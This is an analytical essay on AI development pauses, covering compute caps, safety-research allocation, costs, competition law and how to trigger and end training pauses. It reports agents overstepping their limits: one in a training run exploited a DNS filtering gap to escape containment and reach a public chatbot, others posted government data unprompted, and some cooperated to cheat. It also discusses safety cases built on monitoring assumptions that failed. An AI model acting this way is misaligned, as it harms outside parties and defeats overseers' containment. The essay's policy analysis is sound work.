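Chips and data, like ideas, can accumulate during a pause. Even if a government made companies spend all their computing on customers, the AI Futures Project expects that the companies might generate training data ahead of time and that human engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. It worries more about long international agreements, which could leave huge amounts of computing unused for capability research. It calls this unused computing "dry tinder" because the collapse of such an agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff.

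The risk of overhang is one reason to restrict the use of models rather than their training. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a waiting period during which a company can keep training, partly because delaying training would create an algorithmic overhang. A waiting period can still create an overhang. If a government required researchers to use models at least nine months old and then repealed the rule all at once, researchers could immediately switch to models nine months newer.

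### What a release pause does for capability research

A release pause doesn't take any inputs away from capability research, and it can free chips that would have served customers. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical example of how a company might report its use of computing, capability research takes 64%, customers 19%, safeguards against misuse 4% and other research 4%, and the rest is mostly idle.

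If a release pause moved all the customer computing to capability research, the share for capability research would rise from 64% to 83%. This is an increase of

19 / 64 ≈ 30%.

Under Greenblatt's formula, with labour held constant, software progress would then be about 12% faster.

The 30% is an upper bound. A release pause withholds only the newest model, so customers keep using the older ones. The company saves only the extra computing that the new model would have needed, and it may save none if customers use the old models more heavily. It also loses some customer data it could have trained on and some of the revenue that pays for research.

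A realistic effect is therefore probably a few per cent in either direction. The company could also give the freed chips to safety work. In the same hypothetical company, 4% of computing goes to other research, which includes safety. Moving all customer computing there would make that share nearly six times as large.

### What limits on computing would do

A 15% cap would produce the expected one-year delay only if a shortage of chips slows research considerably. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

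Whitfill and colleagues give computing a very large role in their model of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In the model, it depends on training computing and algorithms, and improving algorithms requires experiments, which also need computing. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and computing grew at steady exponential rates. Given these trends, the model implies that halving the growth rate of computing would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

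Next they applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which computing power grows more slowly from about 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that succeed 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than they otherwise would. The researchers also checked one prediction on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of training computing. Time horizon rose with computing roughly as they expected, although they don't consider this decisive.

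Their model leaves out AI researchers as an input and assumes that chips limit progress but labour does not. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI without needing more chips. METR's November finding makes that assumption harder to defend, because it suggests that AI labour was already speeding up research at one company. Tadepalli disputes this reading. He argues that Anthropic also had good reason to buy more research computing as AI made its staff more productive. Once he allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to under half.

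The choice of policy depends on this disagreement. A waiting period removes the most important input if AI researchers are driving the acceleration, while a cap, which Tadepalli's analysis supports, does so if chips are driving it.

A simulation with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model tested a more drastic measure, a 90% cut in a company's research computing, spread evenly over experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. Takeoff lasted about six times as long in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Progress at first fell to a tenth of its previous pace, then partly recovered because the company kept its existing models and continued to find better algorithms.

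Gan is less pessimistic about what a company can do with few chips. In Gan's model, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of research computing, so a tenfold cut would make takeoff √10, or about 3.2, times as long if the company's total computing stayed constant. But Gan assumes that total computing doubles every six months, so the same cut would stretch an 18-month takeoff to about 33 months, or about 1.8 times as long. A cap set as a percentage of total computing therefore gets weaker over time if the company keeps buying chips.

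The same formula gives a rough check on the 15% cap. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% would delay the end of an 18-month takeoff by about nine months, which is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. But the two estimates are not independent, because Gan took the 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project.

The best evidence against caps comes from the history of algorithms. Peter Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation each took to develop. Half of them would have been possible even if each project had been limited to the computation used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A limit of eight modern chips per project would also have allowed half.

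Barnett's result need not contradict Whitfill and colleagues', because his limits apply to single projects, and a company could run thousands of small projects at once unless a cap also covered its total computing. Half the innovations may also have brought much less than half the progress. His result counts mainly against rules that restrict only large runs, such as a pretraining pause, because researchers can keep making the many algorithmic discoveries that need few chips.

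The timing of the delay matters too. According to AI Futures Project, a cap at a constant percentage causes most of its delay while AI is still fairly weak. A rule that researchers may use only models at least nine months old allows faster progress early on and slows it more later, when the dangers are greater. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as the waiting period overall, or slightly better. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine the two, using the cap to slow progress immediately and the waiting period to help in the long run.

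### Whether the extra time makes models safer

A pause is useful only if people can use the extra time. In 2023 Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would hurt safety research, because researchers learn how to align models by trying methods on real ones and seeing what fails. In her view, the theorists who worked on alignment before capable language models existed had made little progress. If companies stopped at GPT-4, safety researchers would be limited to GPT-4 too. She also argued that an overhang could make progress dangerously fast once the pause ended.

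Amodei also sees little sense in a pause in 2023, and he agrees with Belrose that safety research needs capable models. He disagrees with her conclusion because he thinks researchers now have models capable enough to keep them busy for a year or two.

The incidents of 2026 support him on this point. Researchers can now study agents that cooperate to cheat, and compare badly behaved models with newer, better behaved ones. But the lessons may not carry over to much stronger models, and some of the most worrying behaviour may appear only in those. Belrose's argument therefore still has force against a very long pause in training.

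Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, even if companies used it well. He expects making the risk very small to take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Even Amodei's more modest goal looks distant when compared with the estimates from Lifland's team. Anthropic's six-week delay and its 14-day wait provide only weeks and days. Of the measures in the table, only the 15% cap reaches the lower end of "a year or two", and Larsen and Dean say the year it provides would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

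The kinds of pause also differ in what they give safety researchers to study. A pretraining pause gives them time but no new model. During a release pause, the company's own safety team has the new model, but so do its capability researchers. A waiting period lets safety researchers start testing the new model while capability researchers must wait, so in this respect it answers Belrose's objection better than a training pause does.

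But fourteen days may be too short for that testing. annawang warns that more capable models have problems that are harder to bring out quickly, such as ones that appear when many agents work together or when a model remembers earlier tasks. The period she proposes would start at 10 days and could rise to 90.

### Where the computing for safety research should come from

Safety researchers need computing power as well as time. If a company gives them more computing power, either its customers or its capability researchers get less. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out which of the two should give it up.

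In Gan's model, a company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, it goes from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI along the way. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's example. Safety research in the model builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk.

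Taking the computing from customers reduces their service without delaying new capabilities. If it comes from capability research instead, each capability arrives later, which leaves more time to learn how to handle it. But the company also spends longer at each dangerous level, which increases risk, and its customers wait longer for better models. With Gan's standard numbers, the benefit of more learning time outweighs the added risk, and taking a chip from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than taking one from customers.

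Taking computing from capability research also leaves customers with less in the long run, because they get its chips when it finishes and this delays that. The delay can reverse the choice of where to take the extra safety computing from. If customers could use more than 63.5% of all computing once the research is done, they lose less overall if the extra safety computing comes from them now. If they could use less than that, some of it should come from capability research too.

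If a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have had during the 18 months, safety research can grow from 5% to 14.8% of computing by using what customers give up, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the company also does more of the safety work early, starting with over a third of its chips, the chance falls to 51%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers it by less than one more percentage point. If the chance starts at 25% instead of 75%, doing more of the work early lowers it to 14%.

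Once capability research takes more than about 64% of a company's computing, taking chips from it sets the company back less than taking them from customers, however much computing customers could use later. A company with so many research chips loses little time by giving up a few. According to the accounts that Gan cites, Anthropic spent at least 73% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on things other than paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. This suggests taking chips from capability research. However, the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety work, so capability research's share could still be below 64%.

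A release pause can give safety researchers chips that would have served customers, and a training pause can give them chips that capability researchers would have used. In both cases, the company has to decide to reassign the chips. If it uses them for more capability experiments instead, it takes on the burden of a pause but gains very little safety.

Gan's percentages illustrate how the choice works rather than forecast the risk. They are based on the judgment that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which implies that safety research is very productive. If it were less than about 16% as productive as that, the extra months of exposure would outweigh the extra learning, and taking a chip from capability research would reduce risk less than taking one from customers. Someone who thinks alignment research is making no progress should expect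 less from only slowing down.

Safety research can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project considered a rule under which companies use 70% of their computing to serve customers, 25% for safety research and 5% for capability research. It assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research, bringing the effective total to 10%. In Gan's simulations, a regulator benefits more from knowing whether safety work has such side effects than from knowing whether it is especially productive.

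Gan's advice to do safety work early also seems to clash with the AI Futures Project's view that time late in takeoff is worth more. The Project expects that smarter AIs will help with alignment by then and that the dangers will be greater. Gan's standard case assumes that researchers learn as much from a month of safety work with weak models as with strong ones, and what they learn early can reduce more of the risk because more of it still lies ahead. In Gan's calculations, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive during takeoff before it could make sense to shift its computing, relative to customers' computing, towards the end. Belrose would presumably say that safety research does become that much more productive. Experiments could help show how much more researchers learn from stronger models, which would be useful to anyone choosing when to pause.

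### What outside researchers lose when a model is withheld

Many safety researchers work at universities, nonprofits and small companies, and they can usually study a company's model only after its release. A release pause denies them access while the company's capability researchers keep full access, which is close to the opposite of what a safety measure should do. Outsiders cannot test the withheld model for dangerous behaviour, check the company's claims about it or find out whether their methods still work on it. They have to use older or open-weight models, and their results may be out of date by the time they publish.

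During a training pause, outsiders keep every model they had, and if the company has already released its best one, they have longer to study it before the company trains a better one. The AI Futures Project expects that under a rule requiring a nine-month wait, the public would often get a model before the company's researchers could use it to develop the next one, reversing the usual order. Outside safety researchers would then have months to look for problems before the company used the model to build its successor.

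Companies can give some outsiders access without releasing a model. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have roughly the same access as employees. In his September essay, he wanted them to help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. But this access goes to a few people whose main job is to check on the company, and it does little for a university group that wants to try an unusual idea.

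The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could meet part of a required minimum of computing for safety research by donating computing to outside nonprofits, so that a wider group of researchers benefits. Those researchers could run large experiments on models they already have, but they could not study a withheld model unless the company gave them access.

The Project would also make companies publish the code and results of the safety research they do themselves to meet the minimum. Outsiders could then check the work and build on it, and companies would have little reason to pass off capability research as safety research, since competitors would get the results for free. But a company afraid of leaking secrets may keep its best code and algorithms out of its safety experiments, and outsiders would then learn less from the published work about the models the company actually uses.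 As a compromise, the Project would let companies withhold certain details, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, if auditors approve.

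## What each pause costs and how it changes competition

A company that withholds a finished model has already paid to train it and earns nothing from it until release. If the company postpones training instead, it can keep selling its existing products and loses money only later, when its next model comes out late.

### The cost of a release pause

A rough formula for the cost of a release pause is

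length of the pause × extra revenue per week from the new model + later revenue from customers lost to rivals.

When a company pauses a release, the only revenue it loses is the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, because it keeps selling its older models. If a customer would have moved from a $20 monthly plan to a $100 one to get the new model, the company loses $80 for each month of the pause.

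Suppose a new model would lead the market for 17 weeks, until a rival releases something better, and would earn an extra $100 million in each of those weeks. If the company releases it immediately, it earns an extra $1.7 billion. If it waits six weeks and the rival keeps to its own schedule, the lead shrinks to 11 weeks, a loss of about 35%, and the delay costs $600 million. If customers worth $5 million a week also leave during the delay and stay away for a year, the company loses another $260 million.

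These numbers are made up, but they show why a delay hurts most in a close race. The same six weeks would use up only 12% of a one-year lead.

Some customers move faster than the example assumes. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, a cloud company for web developers. Most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If a model's use halves every six weeks from the day it could have launched, a six-week delay removes half of its lifetime use. But developers who leave this quickly can return just as quickly, so the second term in the formula is probably small for them. It is likely to be larger for a big firm that signs a long contract and trains its staff on one product.

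A release pause costs a company less when chips are scarce. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it needed the capacity for existing subscribers using its Astra models, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company already turning customers away could not have served many more by releasing another model, although it might have charged more.

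### The cost of a training pause

The same shortage means that a training pause can bring in money at first. If OpenAI had moved chips from training to serving customers, it could have sold some of the subscriptions it was refusing. A company with no customers waiting still has to pay for its chips, but it can use them for experiments.

The loss comes when the next model is late. The formula applies to that model, with two corrections. Research done in the meantime improves the late model, which wins back some sales. But the delay may push back later models too, unless the company catches up.

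Over several years, a six-week training pause and a six-week release pause could therefore cost similar amounts. A chief executive may find the training pause easier to defend to shareholders, because the sales it loses are further away and harder to estimate, while the release pause gives up immediate sales that the company can be fairly sure of.

The safety work done during a pause also takes up staff, research time and computing. Anthropic's transfer of researchers to safety work involves more than 100 technical employees, according to Rojas. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI will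 not bill customers for this. OpenAI stops losing training time when the pause ends, but its monitoring continues to use computing.

### Whether lost sales slow research

A release pause leaves researchers with all their tools, but it could still slow them if the company runs short of money. In an early online exchange about slowing AI, one participant argued that restraining deployment would reduce funding and so slow the growth in the best models' capabilities.

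The other participant thought the link was weak. They argued that computing had become cheaper mainly because of general progress in chips, investment in video games and the use of less powerful AI, such as machine translation. Companies also paid for new algorithms and larger training runs without depending much on sales of their most powerful systems. DeepMind had been useful to Google through fairly ordinary products like speech synthesis. A company could also show restraint by releasing the same system more carefully instead of stopping all deployment. The participant conceded several times that all this might change.

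The AI buildout, which Axios calls the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, has made chipmakers far more dependent on demand from AI companies than they were when gamers paid for much of their progress. Google and Meta can still pay for research with advertising revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic cannot.

Still, neither of those two companies has to pay for its research out of current sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget on serving paying customers. To cover the whole budget from sales, it would have needed to earn at least 1/0.27, or about 3.7, times what it spent on computing for those customers, before paying any staff. A company in that position relies heavily on investors. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* describes both companies as preparing share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

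Investors pay for the sales they expect. A release pause of a few weeks should not change those expectations much, especially if investors know that the model exists and works well. Anthropic's research sped up in 2026 even though it withheld its Mythos-class models from the general public for two months. That is only one case, and Anthropic had other models on sale, but it suggests that a short release pause does little to slow research.

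The first participant is probably right about pauses of a year or more, because companies order chips and data centres long in advance, with money that depends on future sales. But a long training pause would have the same effect, because investors would be reluctant to finance a huge data centre for models that the company may not be allowed to train.

### What rivals gain and lose

When a company releases a model, its rivals can send it many questions, collect its answers and train their own model to answer in the same way. This is called distillation, and it is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch. The rivals need only one or more accounts, not the model's weights. In a post on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic refers to "China's distillation attacks" and wants policymakers to disrupt them.

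A company that withholds a model therefore slows its followers too. They can keep copying its older models but get nothing from the new one unless they steal it or obtain its answers through someone with early access. The effect is largest on followers that depend heavily on copying and very small on a rival that can build an equally good model itself. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have already made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies have started to fall behind as a result. He thinks this may be one reason the US companies now feel able to slow down.

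A training pause helps competitors that are behind the pausing company, because they can keep copying its best model, which stays on sale but doesn't improve. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead if the Chinese companies continued at the same speed. It would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a US rival.

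A company that pauses release risks losing customers, but it keeps its technical lead and may even extend it. Pausing training puts that lead at risk, though the company keeps its customers for now.

### The choice facing two companies

Suppose two equally advanced companies must each decide whether to pause training. In the table, 4 is the best result for a company and 1 the worst.

| | Company B continues | Company B pauses |
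|---|---|---|
| **Company A continues** | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 1 |
| **Company A pauses** | A: 1, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

A does better by continuing whatever B does. If B also continues, A gets 2 instead of 1, and if B pauses, A takes the lead. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios uses to explain why no lab wants to slow down alone. The employees who signed the July letter made the same point when they wrote of "intense competitive pressure".

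Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, citing the case in which one developer pauses alone, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The numbers in the table depend on how much a company fears a catastrophe. If A thinks that racing is likely to end in disaster for everyone, it may rank a joint pause above winning the race, and it will then pause if it trusts B to do the same. RogerDearnaley describes a less fearful company, which sees an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, and only 60% if anyone else does. By that company's estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. Every company can believe this about itself, in which case they all keep going.

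In practice, companies have paused alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down in August, while Anthropic said it had no need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI paused again in September, and Anthropic announced its own delay in November. The simple table would not have predicted this because it leaves out the harm that could come from continuing after something has gone wrong, which for OpenAI included the risk of hacking yet another company. The table also treats the decision as all or nothing, when a company can tolerate a delay of a few weeks and a rival can respond later. Neither company has shown that it would pause alone for a year.

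### What the companies say they paid

OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Neither statement includes a figure, so outsiders can't tell how large the costs were. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that at other times it doesn't.

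What a lab loses by pausing also has to be compared with what it loses by carrying on. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. OpenAI has also had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a slower pace had prevented these setbacks, it might have left the company no worse off overall. This argument is plausible for a company that has just had a string of accidents, but less convincing for one that has been careful or lucky. It also gives no reason to slow down more than is needed to prevent the accidents.

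### The charge that slowing down is good business

Critics suspect that the companies want to slow down for commercial reasons, and EconoTimes lists several. A pause could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on artificial superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Overstretched companies could recover and concentrate on profits, and a safety pause would be a convenient public explanation if their models stopped improving.

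Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A commenter in the online discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* says that OpenAI used something like a pause to excuse disappointing finances.

The claim about a plateau is the weakest, since progress at Anthropic was accelerating in the months before its delay. The claim about avoiding laws doesn't fit Anthropic well either, because Amodei wants federal legislation, wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. The claim about blocking competitors has some merit, because he also wants tight export controls, which would hurt Chinese competitors, and large companies can bear the cost of safety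 rules more easily than small ones. A rule can be good for both the public and the company proposing it, and legislators should look most closely at the parts that burden only that company's rivals.

The charge also fits some pauses better than others. A company that cares only about profit might well postpone an expensive training run while it keeps selling its current models. It would have much less reason to withhold or cancel a model it has already paid to train, unless it lacked the chips to serve customers.

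Some of StanislavKrym's readers reply differently. Jacob Young thinks that if Anthropic were using its announcement as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Another commenter, Afterimage, argues that a fake pause would sacrifice Anthropic's reputation for very little gain, except perhaps in the last few months before superintelligence. That exception is troubling because an honest pause would matter most in those months.

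### Why rivals find it hard to pause together

If the table describes the problem correctly, an agreement would solve it, but one may be hard to reach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted to staff in September that competitors might refuse to join a voluntary slowdown, according to Siddiqui. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* also predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get all frontier developers to agree.

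Even companies willing to pause have to consider competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. If the leading AI companies agreed to hold back their new models, customers would have to keep buying the old ones, and the companies would have less reason to lower prices. An agreement to postpone training could face the same objection, because companies also compete to invent things. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement made them overpay can recover three times their losses.

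Good intentions may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. An agreement on specific safety tests would be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, but the companies' lawyers would worry about both.

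Two routes are less risky than a signed pact. A company may decide on its own when to train or sell a model, and competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that binds them all. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something close to the first. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each lab would individually adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Regulators might still object if companies privately discussed who would stop and when. This approach is also weaker than a pact, because a company can withdraw a promise it has made only to itself. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits too, but as Constantin points out, they do not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

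A law would remove most of the antitrust risk and also bind unwilling companies. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Legislators would have to decide how much competition to give up and answer for that decision, which seems better than leaving it to the companies that would profit. But an American law would not bind Chinese companies, and EconoTimes reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

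### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack takes the safety case for pacing as given and asks how pacing, which means slowing research while companies continue to deploy AI, would affect national security. Parrack concludes that the US can do this without seriously harming its security because its most valuable advantage is in computing, where it is years ahead, rather than in research, where it leads by a few months.

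Parrack puts the US computing advantage over China at about nine to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the US 77% of computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at ten to one and growing.

Parrack estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable. Gan's square-root rule gives a similar figure. To match the Chinese company's speed, the US company would need only about 29% of its computing power, and could use the rest for safety, security and customers.

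With about nine units of computing for each one China has, the US could also run about nine times as many AI workers, in the economy and if necessary in the military. If China put half its computing into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 8.5 units left for deployment and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. If three US companies each matched China's research separately, the ratio would fall to 15 to one.

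A slower pace would also give US companies time to protect themselves from spies. Parrack calls the present lead "functionally illusory" if China can remove it overnight by stealing weights, copying algorithms or distilling models. US companies lose little by forgoing a few weeks of research if a rival would have stolen the results anyway.

Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its computing while the US could not. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* supports this worry. It argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab, and that China could already match training runs on about 100,000 chips. If the US has nine times as much computing as China, a company with a quarter of the American total has 2.25 times as much as all of China, so pooling alone would not put China ahead. But if the cap discussed earlier let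 that company use only 15% of its chips for capability research, it would be using about a third as much computing as China has in total, and a pooled Chinese project could exceed that. The US would therefore have to take Chinese research into account when setting its limit, and Parrack suggests using, say, twice as much computing for research as China does.

The next objection is that export controls might fail. The nine-to-one lead depends on keeping advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and that China will rely partly on smuggling. If that is right, the lead is fairly safe for a pause in the next year or two but less safe for a long one. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want stricter controls alongside pacing, which makes sense because every chip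 that reaches China reduces the time the US can spend on safety without losing its lead.

The last objection is that the US might slow down too much and lose its lead by accident. On Parrack's figures, a US company that was two months behind and returned to full speed would do research 1.9 times as fast as China, so it would catch up in 2/(1.9 − 1), or about 2.2, months. But the 1.9 figure assumes that both sides have equally capable models. A Chinese lab that was ahead would have more capable AI doing its research, and late in takeoff that could matter more than having fewer chips. The US can therefore take more risk with its lead now than it could once AI does most of the research.

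On the whole, Parrack makes a good case for slowing research for some months and a weaker one for slowing it for years. The argument does not support a long release pause. Much of the American advantage comes from deploying AI widely, and a release pause would give that up while research continued at full speed. But wide deployment gives Chinese companies more answers to copy, so the US would have to combine it with better defences against distillation.

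## How to run a training pause

A company that pauses training has to decide what triggers the pause, which runs stop, what work may continue, what its staff must fix, who approves the restart and what happens if the fix fails. It is best to settle these points in advance, because each extra day of a pause costs money and delays training. OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026 and again in September, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November. Both companies explained their triggers fairly well but said much less about how they would decide to restart.

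### What triggers the pause

Most leading AI companies have a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early frameworks and found conditions for halting both development and deployment if a company's safeguards were too weak for the risk. Companies typically planned to test models during training, before deployment and after it. The tests during training matter most for a training pause, because a test just before launch comes too late to stop the training.

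OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. Missing safeguards are therefore a reason to pause a release at High and to pause training at Critical.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, was Critical in cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI paused the internal work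 with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

"Cannot rule out" is a good standard for triggering a pause. Waiting for proof that Astra was Critical would have required OpenAI to keep developing and testing the model without adequate protection.

Anthropic withdrew its earlier promise to pause in February 2026, and version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy seems to contain a more conditional one. A reader commenting on the short story *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* quotes an appendix that would have the company "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained". By this reader's account, the duty also ends when Anthropic has used up its lead over competitors. A company with a two-month lead would have two months to find a fix, however serious the danger, and a company in second place would not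 have to pause at all. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely, but he states this only as an intention and sets no threshold.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focused on how the company uses a model. It called for a review of the safety argument before an external launch, and also before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the three, OpenAI's Critical threshold is the most direct trigger for a training pause, because it depends on the model's capabilities rather than on rivals' actions or the launch date.

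An incident in a training run, rather than a threshold, triggered OpenAI's second pause. On 20 September, an agent practising web searches on an offline copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped this run first and later paused the rest of its work with its most capable models.

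OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape of 20 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) instead links it to separate incidents on federal websites that OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. In one of them, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. The cause matters for the restart, because closing a gap in a DNS filter does not stop agents that are allowed to use the internet from misusing it.

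No incident or announced threshold prompted Anthropic's delay. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the company decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". A company that acts this early can prevent harm that it would otherwise respond to only after an incident. But nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the decision, and it gives no way to tell when the company would delay again.

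### Safety cases or limits on research

Some people want a company to pause training whenever it cannot show that continuing is safe. The usual way to show this is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a training run, the claim might be that the agents cannot harm anyone outside the company. The company gives its reasons, such as that the agents have no internet access, and its evidence for each one. If reviewers find a reason unconvincing, the company pauses the run until it has fixed that part of the argument.

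On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misbehaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to anticipate than that of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

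Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, opposes relying on safety cases. Even if a company had a magic box that infallibly predicted whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, Westover thinks it would be a mistake to pause only when the box predicted harm. Thieves could steal the company's algorithms and build the dangerous model themselves. The warning might also come too late for the company to stop in time. And rivals would find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now, to its own disadvantage, gives them a reason to do the same.

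According to Westover, nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. So reviewers would have to rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Regulators could favour some companies over others, and companies would have a reason to avoid the tests most likely to reveal bad behaviour.

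Westover would instead restrict the inputs to research, regardless of the evidence about a particular model. A government could forbid companies from using models from the last six months, or any model made after January 2026, for AI research. It could also limit the compute companies use for this research, perhaps to 10% of what they use at the end of 2026, or to zero. An inspector can check a date or an amount of compute far more easily than an argument about a model's intentions.

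The September incident gives some support to both sides. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run. The company wrote that this case relied on two assumptions: the model had no way to reach the internet, and if it ever did get through, monitoring would catch it. The first assumption was false, and reviewers had let the run go ahead, which is the kind of failure Westover expects. But because OpenAI had written the assumption down, it could see at once which part of the argument had failed and which other runs relied on the same assumption.

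Limits on inputs would not have prevented the escape, since a single agent found the gap, but they would slow the growth of capabilities across the whole field while nobody knows how to make a safety case rigorous. A safety case slows that growth only incidentally, but it can help a company decide whether a particular run may go ahead. Westover also considers risk assessment important, but wants people to judge the company's activities as a whole.

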